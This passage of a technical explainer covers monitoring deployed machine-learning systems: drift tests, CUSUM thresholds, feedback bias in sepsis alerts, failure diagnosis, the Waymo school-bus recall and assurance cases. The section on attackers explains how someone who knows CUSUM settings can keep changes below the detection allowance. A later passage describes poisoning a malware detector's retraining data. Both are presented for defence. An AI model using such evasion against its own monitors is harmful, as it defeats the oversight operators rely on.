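Staff can be the quickest source of warning, as when nurses' complaints led the University of Michigan to pause its sepsis alerts. Override rates are harder to interpret. A rise can mean that the alerts have got worse or that staff are tired of them, and a rate near zero can mean that nobody is checking the alerts.

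Specification failure can occur without changing any of the measures in the table. The program that chose patients for extra care by predicting their costs could have run for years without triggering a warning.

A model can help cause the outcomes it wrongly predicts. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, imagine a hospital that withholds ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, from patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model puts stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure in this group. More of them die without the machine, so the model looks accurate, and retraining it on those deaths lowers the prediction further. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* derives the conditions under which a model does this kind of harm and still ranks patients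 well. To find such failures, someone has to monitor how well the model serves its purpose using data it did not learn from, such as outcomes for similar patients at hospitals that don't use it.

### A test for changed inputs

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same distribution. For images and long patient records, a common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a similarity score k(a, b), which is 1 for identical cases and near 0 for very different ones:

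MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 among last year's X-rays, 0.62 among this month's and 0.55 between the two groups. Then MMD² = 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.12. To check whether chance could explain this, the program pools the images and splits them at random into two new groups 999 times, recalculating MMD² each time. If nine of the random splits give 0.12 or more, the p-value is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.01. This means that if nothing had changed, a difference at least this large would appear in about one test in 100.

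Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, ran this test on 239,235 chest X-rays taken from 2016 to 2020 in a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. They used a classifier to check each image for 14 findings, and repeatedly compared 500 images from one period with 500 from a later one. When COVID-19 arrived, the classifier's average AUC barely changed. A test that combined features of the images with the classifier's outputs did detect the change in the data, though late.

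The steady AUC is weak evidence that the classifier was still good enough. COVID-19 was not among its 14 findings, so missing the disease could not lower its AUC. The labels used to calculate the AUC also came from a program that reads radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that drift can make such automatic labels unreliable too.

The test needed a lot of data. In another experiment, the researchers replaced part of the newer sample with images of men. With 4,000 images in each sample, the test detected the change once they had replaced 40%, but with 500 it detected nothing. A small hospital can take months to collect 4,000 X-rays. Sensitivity also varied between groups of patients. Adding 5% more patients aged 18 to 35 triggered an alarm, but for patients over 65 it took 30%, so the absence of an alarm is less reassuring for older people.

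Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, simulated monitoring on the past records of 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicted whether a patient on a general medical ward would die in hospital within two weeks. They applied the MMD test to the model's outputs, so the monitor did not have to wait to learn which patients died. The monitor detected a shift when staff at one hospital changed how often they ordered two blood tests, which was accompanied by a fall of 0.12 in AUC for patients with respiratory disease. It detected no shift when two hospitals upgraded their test for heart damage.

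Whether a shift was detected also depended on the length of the period compared. Comparing the pandemic months all at once showed no shift, but a moving 14-day window revealed one in April 2020, during Ontario's first lockdown. Subasri and colleagues then updated the model whenever the monitor raised an alarm, which worked better than updating on a fixed schedule. The paper reports an AUC gain of 0.44 over an unchanged model. This may be a misprint, since the other gains it reports from retraining are about 0.04 or 0.05.

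### Detection delay and false alarms

A small change can be invisible in any one week and obvious over several. The cumulative sum method, CUSUM, adds up the evidence as it arrives:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − μ − k)

Here xᵢ is the latest reading, μ is the normal average and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. An alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold h, and a second sum detects falls in the same way. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives k = σ/2 and h = 4σ as common settings, where σ is the standard deviation of the readings. Bourazas explains in *Statistical Process Control* (2026) that the best k is half the shift one wants to detect.

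Suppose a sepsis alert normally fires for 15% of patients each week, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. That makes k = 1 and h = 8. After week 3, the laboratory installs equipment that gives slightly higher readings.

| Week | Alert rate (%) | Rate − 15 − 1 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 17 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 15 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 17 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 20 | 4 | 7 |
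| 7 | 18 | 2 | 9 |
| 8 | 19 | 3 | 12 |

The alarm sounds in week 7, the fourth week with the new equipment. With a threshold of 10, or 5σ, it would sound in week 8. A simpler rule that sounds the alarm only when a single week exceeds 21%, three standard deviations above normal, would have missed the change.

A higher alarm threshold greatly reduces false alarms but slightly delays detection. In standard tables, a threshold of 4σ gives a false alarm about every 168 readings and catches a shift of one standard deviation after about eight. At 5σ, false alarms come about every 465 readings and detection takes about ten. For a hospital that checks weekly, that is a false alarm about every three years at 4σ and every nine years at 5σ. After a software update, when trouble is more likely, the hospital can start the cumulative sum at half the threshold instead of at zero. SigmaXL, a maker of statistical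 software, calculates that at 5σ this cuts the delay to about six readings, with a false alarm about every 430.

These figures assume that readings are independent and vary around a fixed average, which is rarely true of hospital data. One of the people Owens and colleagues interviewed sees drift within every week, because staff get more done on Mondays than on Fridays. A hospital should therefore set its threshold using its own past data.

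*KAISEN* (2026) tested CUSUM thresholds for monitoring the performance gap between patient groups, using data for diabetes and sepsis models with artificial drift added. As the threshold rose from 4σ to 8σ, false alarms fell and the average detection delay grew from 1.25 to 5.25 monitoring periods. At every threshold, CUSUM detected only four of the six changes, and the average delay excludes the two it missed.

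### Why repeated tests need correction

A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm is reasonable if a hospital runs it once. If the hospital runs it every week on fresh data, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%

The simplest correction divides the 5% among the 52 tests, so that an alarm requires a p-value below about 0.00096. With 999 random splits, the MMD test cannot give a p-value below 0.001, so the corrected monitor would never raise an alarm, however large the change, unless it used more splits. Even with more splits, the stricter threshold will make it miss more small changes. Kore and colleagues did not correct their p-values for repeated testing, so a single value just under 0.05 in their results is weak evidence of a change.

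False alarms increase with the number of things a hospital monitors. Running twenty tests each week at the 5% level produces about 52 false alarms a year. Dolin and colleagues recommend methods that limit the expected share of alarms that are false. These usually miss fewer real changes than methods that limit the chance of even one false alarm.

*Sequential Drift Detection in Deep Learning Classifiers* (2020) points out that a known false-alarm rate can still be too high if real changes are rare. If a daily check gives a false alarm every 100 days and a real change occurs every two years, staff will investigate about seven false alarms for each real change. Most sepsis alerts are wrong for the same reason.

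### Drift that does no harm

An alarm can also correctly detect a change that is unimportant. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, altered the internal features of two public X-ray classifiers in ways that did not affect the final layers' outputs. A monitor of the features raised an alarm for all six changes, while a monitor of the outputs raised none. When they altered the images themselves, for example by blurring or darkening them, the feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%.

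Hospitals have reason to monitor features as well as outputs. The average change in the predicted probabilities was the best guide to how much those probabilities would worsen, but the feature monitor was the best guide to losses in AUC. Neither classifier met the researchers' own minimum for accuracy, so the experiment is better evidence of what each monitor responds to than of how many needless alarms a hospital would get.

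Monitoring AUC can miss harm. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes seven models of acute kidney injury that ranked patients about equally well for nine years while their predicted probabilities drifted away from the actual rates. A hospital that treated everyone above a 10% predicted risk would, over time, have treated too many or too few patients.

Counting outputs is crude but can catch serious problems without any labels. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which a software update to a mammography machine tripled the share of women whom a breast-screening AI recalled for further examination, although nobody had changed the AI.

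### Labels that come late or never

Late labels add to the detection delay. If antivirus labels take 30 days to settle and CUSUM needs ten daily readings, the alarm comes 40 days after the change. In the meantime, input and output monitors can prompt people to label some recent cases early.

When routine work doesn't produce labels, specialists have to review a sample of cases, and that sample must match the current mix. Suppose that a system is wrong for 5% of men and 20% of women, and that reviewers check 90 men and 10 women each month because that was once the patient mix. If nine in ten patients are now women, the true error rate is 18.5%, but the reviewers still estimate 6.5%.

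Some developers have a second AI model grade the answers of a clinical system, but the grader can also change. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends having the grader regularly re-grade a fixed set of cases labelled by clinicians, to check whether it has changed. Clinicians should also review new cases, because the grader's criteria may miss the harm that matters.

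### When a useful alert looks worse

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would go into septic shock without an alert. The alert flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100, so its sensitivity is 80% and its positive predictive value is 40%. Staff treat the flagged patients and prevent shock in half of the 80. The records then contain 60 cases of shock, 40 of them in flagged patients. Measured sensitivity has fallen to 67% and positive predictive value to 20%, although the model is the same and 40 people have avoided septic shock.

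Here the label is an event that treatment prevents, so a useful alert looks worse than it is. The error can go the other way with a label based on treatment, like the one Wong and colleagues used, making an alert look better than it is.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated the effect of prevented events. When a model raised the probability of treatment by 0.16, measured sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and positive predictive value by about 65%. Their correction estimates how many events the treatment prevented and adds them back:

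true PPV = measured PPV + (share of all patients whose event was prevented) / (share of patients flagged)

In the example this is 0.20 + 0.04/0.20 = 0.40, which is correct. The 0.04 is hard to estimate because it requires knowing how well the treatment works in these patients. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, so it does not yet fit a sepsis score that changes every 15 minutes.

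A hospital could avoid the estimate by hiding the alert for a random group of patients, so that the alert could not affect their outcomes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) lists such groups as one way to get unbiased data, but Ansari and colleagues point out that withholding an alert may put patients at risk once the alert is part of normal care.

In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) monitor a model using only patients who received no extra treatment. Because these patients are mostly low-risk, their overall event rate is misleading, so the method checks the event rate among those with the same predicted risk. If about 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the event, the model is still sound. On real data, the method raised an alarm during the pandemic for a model that predicts nausea after surgery.

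The comparison is valid if, among patients with the same predicted risk, staff do not choose whom to treat using signs missing from the model's inputs, or if the way they use those signs does not change over time. Both conditions are doubtful for sepsis, because a nurse can see that a patient looks ill, and staff may come to rely more on the alert. If staff treat nearly everyone the alert flags, there are also few untreated high-risk patients to learn from.

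Balcarcel and colleagues suggest an easier step, recording how often staff follow the alerts. If staff usually follow them and fewer patients go into shock, the model's accuracy may be falling because treatment is preventing the shock it predicted. If staff mostly ignore the alerts, treatment cannot explain the fall, and the model has probably got worse.

### Attackers and robot fleets

An attacker can try to evade the monitor as well as the detector. CUSUM is largely insensitive to shifts smaller than its allowance, so an attacker who knows the settings can keep each change below that size. *Change Point Models for Real-time Cyber Attack Detection in Connected Vehicle Environment* (2020) applies CUSUM to the safety messages that vehicles send one another. After each alarm, the method recalculates the normal level and starts again from zero. This is sensible after a lasting natural change,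 but during an attack it would base the normal level on the attacker's data.

Reviewing the files a detector is unsure about does not reveal malware that it confidently passed, and random checks seldom find it. If one passed file in 10,000 is malicious, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing one. Vendors can learn more by rescanning old files once newer detections exist, and by tracing each known infection back to the file that the detector missed. They can also keep some checks on their own servers, where attackers who buy the product cannot study them.

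Robot fleets have the opposite difficulty, because serious accidents are obvious but rare. Suppose a robotaxi fleet drives two million miles a week and has a serious collision every ten million miles on average. Its operator should expect four collisions in 20 weeks, or eight if the rate doubles. But eight or more would also happen about 5% of the time at the old rate, so 20 weeks of data would still leave some doubt about whether the rate had changed.

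Operators can get earlier warning from more frequent events, such as hard braking or requests for remote help. These are proxies, and an update that reduces requests for help may not make vehicles safer. Some events also justify action after a single occurrence. When a Waymo vehicle drove into a closed freeway lane, the useful response was to find out why without waiting for a trend.

### Who pays, and who may switch the system off

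Dolin and colleagues argue that monitoring with known error rates should be standard for medical AI, and cite a review in which only 9% of AI tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for monitoring after release. They propose testing first whether the data have changed and then whether performance has fallen by more than an agreed amount τ:

performance before − performance now > τ

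This requires a hospital to decide in advance how much loss it will accept, which is a clear improvement on occasional checks. But a valid test can still mislead if the measurements are flawed. It can show that accuracy is unchanged when accuracy is measured against a bad label, or that an alert has deteriorated when it is still useful. Hospitals should also measure performance on a schedule, since concept drift can occur without a visible change in the inputs.

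Rotalinti and colleagues, reporting the consensus of an expert group convened by the British medicines and devices regulator, add that the urgency of the response should depend on the drift's speed, size, cause and potential harm. A sudden, large change in a system that decides which patients doctors see first may justify suspending the system at once, while a slow, small change can wait for planned maintenance. The group gives no universal thresholds because the acceptable risk depends on the use, so each hospital must still agree on thresholds with its supplier.

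The same review says that emerging rules make the manufacturer mainly responsible for monitoring. But much of the work falls to hospitals, which hold the outcome records and employ the people who can interpret them. Reviewing 200 records a month at 15 minutes each takes 50 hours. Owens and colleagues found no well-resourced monitoring plan even at large academic centres, and suggest that some institutions have a reason not to look for harm, since they are not always liable for harm they did not know about. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* adds that many health systems lack the equipment and expertise. A purchase contract should therefore state who supplies the data, who reviews the cases and who pays for both. Responsibility is simpler to assign when a robotaxi company runs its own fleet, because the company has the data and bears the cost.

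Shared methods could make monitoring cheaper for small hospitals. On 18 November 2026, Marcus Schabacker, chief executive of the medical device safety non-profit ECRI, said it has an FDA contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use. ECRI is looking for hospitals to take part, but he named none and gave no timetable or contract value, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI's existing network for reporting device problems now also covers AI and has begun to receive reports.

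Schabacker urged hospitals to decide, before they introduce a tool, who has the authority to intervene. Health Data Management separates the authority to override one result, to suspend the system across a unit and to restart it. Whoever is treating the patient must be able to override a result. One senior person on duty should be able to suspend the system alone, because a committee may take days to meet. A restart can wait for evidence that somebody has found and fixed the fault.

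Other systems need different shutdown arrangements. Switching off a malware detector exposes the network, so its owner needs an earlier version to restore. Anyone near a robot arm should be able to stop it. Authorities as well as operators can suspend robotaxis, as California's freeway ban on Waymo showed.

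## Finding the cause of a failure and repairing it

The team that runs a failing system has to find the cause before repairing it, because a repair aimed at the wrong cause can make the failure worse. For example, if a laboratory starts sending results in the wrong units, retraining a sepsis alert on those results only fits the alert to the faulty numbers.

A sensible order is to check for a broken data feed, then a changed mix of cases, then a changed relation between inputs and correct answers, then an attacker, and finally a bad specification. The early checks are quick, and an undetected fault in the data would distort all the later ones.

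### Ruling out a broken feed

A sudden drop in performance usually has a technical cause. Guan and colleagues distinguish shifts, which tend to reduce performance gradually, from anomalies such as missing values or default placeholders, which can cause sudden and serious errors. The team should find the date of the drop and compare it with a log of changes to equipment, software, diagnostic codes and alert thresholds.

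Investigators can rerun the system on stored inputs from a month when it performed well. If the outputs differ from those recorded at the time, somebody has changed the model or the software around it. If they match, the cause lies in the new inputs or in the labels used to score them.

This check is especially useful when an outside supplier runs the model and can change it without notice. In a study cited by Guan and colleagues, GPT-4 took the same radiology examination twice, several months apart, and chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of the difference may have been chance, since a language model's answers can vary from one minute to the next. Repeating the questions several times on one day would show how much.

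### Separating the mix from the relation

Suppose that a hospital alert's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. It used to be right for 95% of patients on general wards and 70% of those on cancer wards. General wards had 80% of the patients then and have 50% now. With the old accuracy on each ward, the two mixes give

0.80 × 95 + 0.20 × 70 = 90

0.50 × 95 + 0.50 × 70 = 82.5

The new mix therefore explains 7.5 of the ten lost points, and something else must have caused the other 2.5. If the team now measures 95% on general wards and 65% on cancer wards, it should look for that cause on the cancer wards.

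The split depends on the order of the calculation. With the new accuracies and the old mix, overall accuracy would be 89%, which attributes one point to the cancer wards' decline and nine to the mix. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023), Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky avoid having to choose between the old and new mixes. They compare the model's errors on a shared distribution S, made up of cases that are reasonably common both before and after the change. If R(x) is the average error for input x, then

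increase in error = (E_S[R_old] − E_old[R_old]) + E_S[R_new − R_old] + (E_new[R_new] − E_S[R_new])

The middle term measures the changed relation, and the first and last measure the changed inputs. With a shared mix of 65% general and 35% cancer patients, the three terms are 3.75, 1.75 and 4.5 points. A large last term means that many new cases are of a kind that was rare in the old data, so the team probably needs to collect and label more of them.

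The method requires correct answers for recent cases and enough overlap between old and new inputs. It also counts the effect of anything missing from the inputs as a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. If cancer patients have become sicker in ways the record does not capture, the middle term grows even though the disease behaves as before. Groups that are too broad cause a similar error, so the 2.5 points might disappear if the team separated transplant patients from other cancer patients. Rotalinti and colleagues warn that a fall in performance alone does not establish concept drift.

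The remainder may also be due to chance. An accuracy of 80% measured on 400 patients has a margin of error of about four points, so the team would need several thousand patients to be confident that a loss of 2.5 points is real.

### Checking for an opponent and a bad specification

If the relation has changed, somebody may have changed it on purpose. Malware that reappears soon after each update is one sign, but a vendor can check without waiting for several updates by running a second detector, built differently and never released, on the same files. A new programming tool should cause more errors in both detectors, while attackers who test their files against the released detector should fool it more often than the unreleased one. Similar error rates do not rule out an attacker, because an attack designed on one model can work on another.

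The team checks the specification last because it cannot tell from the data whether the specification is right. Somebody has to review a sample of harmful cases to see whether the system did what its label, reward or rule required. If it did, the specification is at fault. When the first sign of trouble is a complaint and accuracy has not fallen, the team should start with this check.

### Choosing a repair

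| Cause | Usual repair | How the repair can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Broken feed or software fault | Patch it | The patch disturbs something else |
| Changed frequency of outcomes | Recalibrate | The relation has changed too |
| Changed relation or new kinds of case | Retrain | The model forgets old cases or learns from tainted data |
| Opponent | Patch the weakness and retrain often | The opponent adapts |
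| Bad specification | Rewrite the requirement, label or reward | The new version conflicts with another requirement |
| Unknown cause, or no safe repair yet | Restrict or withdraw the system | People no longer have another way to do the work |

Recalibration changes the predicted probabilities or the alert threshold and leaves the rest of the model alone. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis that underestimates risk at one where 20% do. If only the frequency differs, the second hospital can multiply the odds of every prediction by

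(0.20/0.80) / (0.10/0.90) = 2.25

Recalibration can raise a prediction of 30% to 49%, for example. It keeps the patients in the same order, so it cannot repair a model that has started to rank them badly.

Retraining can repair the ranking, but it can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses what it had learned about older cases. Guan and colleagues warn of blind spots for rare conditions and particular groups of patients. Developers can mix old examples into the new training data or freeze the important parts of the model. They should also test each version on a fixed collection of rare cases, since the loss would barely change overall accuracy.

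When an alert leads to effective treatment, it can bias the data used to retrain the model. If early treatment cuts the rate of septic shock among flagged patients from 40% to 20%, a model retrained on their records learns to predict a 20% risk for similar patients. If the hospital raises alerts only above 25%, the alerts for these patients stop, staff treat them later, and more of them go into shock. Developers can limit this bias by recording who was treated because of an alert and estimating what the risk would have been without that treatment.

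Attackers can deliberately influence training data. A malware author could pack hundreds of harmless programs with the same unusual compression tool he plans to use for his malware, and spread them until a security vendor collects them. A detector retrained on these files could learn to treat the tool as a sign that a program is harmless. Checking the labels would not catch this, because they would all be correct. The vendor can limit how many training files come from one source, and test each new version of the detector on known malware packed with the same tool.

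Operators can withdraw a system before they know why it failed. Waymo restricted its robotaxis in this way after they entered freeway construction zones, but chose not to after they drove past stopped school buses.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, passing close to children who were getting off. NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October. Its investigators judged that similar incidents had probably happened before, because the fleet drove about two million miles a week (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

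Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company's software had long included features to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, robotaxis waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that they were in its way and moved off to clear the road. The features for avoiding delays to buses had done no harm in this situation until the predictions changed, so tests of either part alone could easily have missed the fault. The underlying problem was a specification failure, because nothing ensured that stopping for children took priority over keeping out of a bus's way.

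Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. The company installed new software on all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December and reported 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

The Austin school district in Texas documented 19 violations by Waymo robotaxis. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in one of them, a robotaxi stopped briefly and then moved while a student was crossing. It also reports that Atlanta's schools recorded six violations. The Austin district asked Waymo to stop driving when children travel to and from school, but Waymo declined and said its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

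By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. That was five more than about seven weeks earlier, in a period that included the winter holidays, so the Austin figures do not show a clear improvement.

The November repair could not have removed the cause of one of these incidents. On 12 January 2026, a robotaxi stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the robotaxi drove past while the stop arms were still out. This account comes from the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five ordinary passenger cars also passed the bus. A safer rule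 would keep the robotaxi stopped if either its software or the assistant identified the signals as active. A mistake would then usually cause only a short delay.

Safety engineer Phil Koopman doubts that Waymo's explanation covered even the earlier incidents. Waymo had described vehicles that yielded and then moved off too soon, but in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* he notes that in many of the videos the robotaxi did not visibly stop or slow down. This would suggest a second fault, perhaps in recognising the bus or its signals. Waymo's work with the district to collect data on different light patterns is consistent with that, but does not prove it.

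Koopman also divides Waymo's 24 violations by its fleet of about 200 robotaxis in Austin to get 12%, which he compares with roughly 1% of human drivers. The comparison is unfair to Waymo because a robotaxi drives for much of the day and passes far more buses than a private car does. The useful figure is violations per encounter with a stopped bus, which neither side has published.

His proposed remedy is more convincing. He argues that until Waymo had proved the repair, it should have put stopped school buses outside its operating limits, for example by avoiding known bus stops at pick-up times. Like the freeway restriction, such a limit would not depend on the software recognising the situation it was getting wrong. Waymo would have lost some business on school days, but it had no good evidence that the repair worked.

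On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the date Waymo gave for completing the repair. The query will assess whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It could lead to a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the repair failed, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out.

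NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, so "a majority" is hard to interpret. If 20 incidents happened in the two months before the repair and 30 in the year after it, most would have come after the repair even though the monthly rate had fallen from 10 to 2.5, but the problem would still not be solved.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March", and it welcomed further discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). Citations miss violations that nobody records, and the period included the summer holidays. If the violations did stop in March, the cause was probably something Waymo changed after November.

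### Approving updates in advance

A company that can update its product quickly can also spread a bad update quickly. For medical AI, the FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan. The maker of a medical device normally needs the agency's agreement before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. With a plan, it can ask for approval of a set of future updates when it applies to sell the device. The plan has three parts:

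1. A description of the permitted changes, such as retraining on new patients from the same kind of ward.
2. A protocol that sets out which data the maker will use, how it will retrain and test the model, what results an update must achieve, and how it will reach users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes and of how the protocol controls those risks.

An update that follows the plan needs no new application. For instance, a plan for a sepsis alert might permit quarterly retraining if sensitivity stays above 80% and falls by no more than three percentage points in any age group. Extending the alert to children would fall outside this plan and need a separate review.

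Rotalinti and colleagues see such plans as one way to respond to drift while keeping patients safe. But a plan cannot cover a change nobody foresaw, and badly written criteria can allow quality to decline. If each update may be one point less accurate than the last, accuracy can fall by ten points over ten updates without breaking the rule, so the plan should also require each version to be compared with the original. The maker also needs fresh test data, because each version it tries on the same data is another chance for an inadequate one to pass by luck.

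| | Medical device with a plan | Malware detector | Waymo robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check before release | FDA approves the method, and the maker tests each update | Vendor's own tests | Waymo's own tests |
| Speed of release | Once an update passes the agreed tests | Often daily or faster | 12 days for the school-bus repair |
| Main danger | A change that the plan did not foresee | One bad update reaches every customer | A new release disturbs behaviour that used to work |

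How quickly a failure needs to be diagnosed and repaired depends on how fast the system's environment changes. Guan and colleagues cite a study of 1.83 million hospital discharges in Maryland in which models that predicted deaths could remain effective for more than a year. The Android malware detector trained by Chen and colleagues lost much of its accuracy within six months. A review lasting several months would therefore do little harm in a hospital but could leave a malware detector badly out of date.

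Releasing updates quickly is also risky. In July 2024, a faulty configuration update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted hospitals and airlines. Vendors can reduce this risk by sending each update to a small share of customers first and reversing it automatically if machines start to fail. Even an hour's delay before the wider release can be enough to expose a fault of this kind, but it will not show that a detector has become worse at catching malware.

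Waymo also released its repair in stages, but NHTSA had not agreed to any test in advance. The email *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025) shows that on 24 November, a week after Waymo had finished installing the software, the head of the agency's defects office was still asking the company whether it had a fix. An update also makes earlier evidence somewhat less useful. Koopman notes that most of Waymo's 100 million miles were driven on other versions of the software, so they provide little evidence of how a new version treats school buses.

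Robotaxi companies could follow the medical plans and agree on a pass mark before they release a repair. As with freeway closures, a company would need about 3,000 varied encounters with stopped school buses, and no violations, to show a violation rate below one in 1,000. Waymo's chief safety officer, quoted by Education Week (2026), said the fleet encounters school buses thousands of times a week. Even if only a tenth of these encounters involve a bus with its signals on, the fleet could reach 3,000 within a few months, with human safety drivers on board to protect children during the test.

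## Building an assurance case

Before a hospital switches on a sepsis alert, somebody has to explain why a good test result and a monitoring plan are enough for that use. An assurance case gives this explanation as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated purpose. If it concerns only safety, engineers usually call it a safety case.

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the 1957 Windscale reactor fire (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, 2025). Regulators set goals and left companies to show how they met them, since detailed rules can fall behind a fast-changing technology. Offshore oil companies adopted them after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the approach spread to high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017.

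### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement, and evidence as an item that establishes facts, such as a test result. An argument is the reasoning that connects them. Suppose a hospital claims that its alert will catch at least 60% of sepsis cases next year, and its evidence is a test on last year's records. The argument has to show why last year's result should still hold, for example because the wards, laboratory equipment and alert threshold will stay the same. A safety case can easily omit this reasoning, and distribution shift can then make the claim false while the evidence remains accurate.

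Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a standard way to draw such a case as a diagram, with the main claim at the top.

| Element | Usual shape | Example for a sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | The alert is acceptably safe on adult wards |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | The software version, the threshold and what "acceptably safe" means |
| Strategy (the argument) | Parallelogram | Consider each way in which the alert could fail |
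| Assumption | Oval marked A | Nurses still check patients who have no alert |
| Justification | Oval marked J | Why this list of failures is sufficient |
| Solution (evidence) | Circle | Results of a test on the hospital's own patients |

Arrows run from each goal to the smaller goals or evidence that support it. A diamond under a goal means nobody has developed its support yet. A black square points to a separate argument about confidence, such as why readers should believe the list of hazards is complete. A reviewer can use the diagram to find claims with nothing beneath them, but has to read the evidence to judge its quality.

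### AMLAS, stage by stage

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, sets out the best-developed method for learned components. The method has six stages, each with a GSN pattern for developers to fill in. Developers work through the stages while building the component, and return to an earlier stage when a later one exposes a problem.

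1. Scoping. Engineers decide which of the system's safety requirements the component has to meet, without yet mentioning machine learning. For a self-driving car, the component might have to identify pedestrians on or near a crossing when the car is 50 metres away. The requirement can be less demanding if another part of the car also guards against a missed pedestrian.
2. Requirements. Engineers turn this into quantities that they can measure on a model, such as locating a person to within five pixels, whatever the person's pose. They also consider how much each error matters. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is worse than misreading it as 30 mph. Experts or simulations then check whether a model that met these requirements would make the system safe.
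3. Data. Developers specify how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the data must be. They then prepare separate sets for development, internal testing and verification. In one example, 43 road signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction give 16,856 combinations. Developers have to justify any gaps that matter.
4. Learning. Developers train candidate models, test them on the internal data and log the reasons for their choices. If several models meet the requirements, one may miss fewer stop signs while another raises fewer false alarms, so the log should explain the trade-off.
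5. Verification. People who are sufficiently independent of the developers try to make the model fail on data that the developers have not seen. They can also use formal proofs, but must show that what they prove corresponds to the safety requirement.
6. Deployment. Engineers test the component inside the whole system and plan how to monitor the assumptions on which the earlier evidence depends. They also plan for wrong inputs, including adversarial ones.

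Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, follow a stop-sign detector through these stages. For verification, they propose adding simulated fog until the detector no longer meets its requirements, then comparing that amount of fog with the amount expected on the road. For deployment, they suppose the car's small computer must store the model's numbers less precisely, so the engineers repeat the verification tests on that computer.

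AMLAS relies on the system's safety requirements being correct, an assumption stated explicitly in its first diagram. A team can therefore complete all six stages for a component that meets the wrong requirement. The method also focuses on models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed afterwards. Paterson and colleagues leave open how to set precise safety measures and how to justify the data from a safety perspective, so AMLAS structures the safety argument but does not set the threshold a component must meet.

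### From the component to the whole system

A robotaxi can be dangerous even if its detector recognises every pedestrian. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), the companion to AMLAS, addresses the rest of the system. Its eight stages lead to a claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. The argument is divided into safety within the operating limits and safety outside them.

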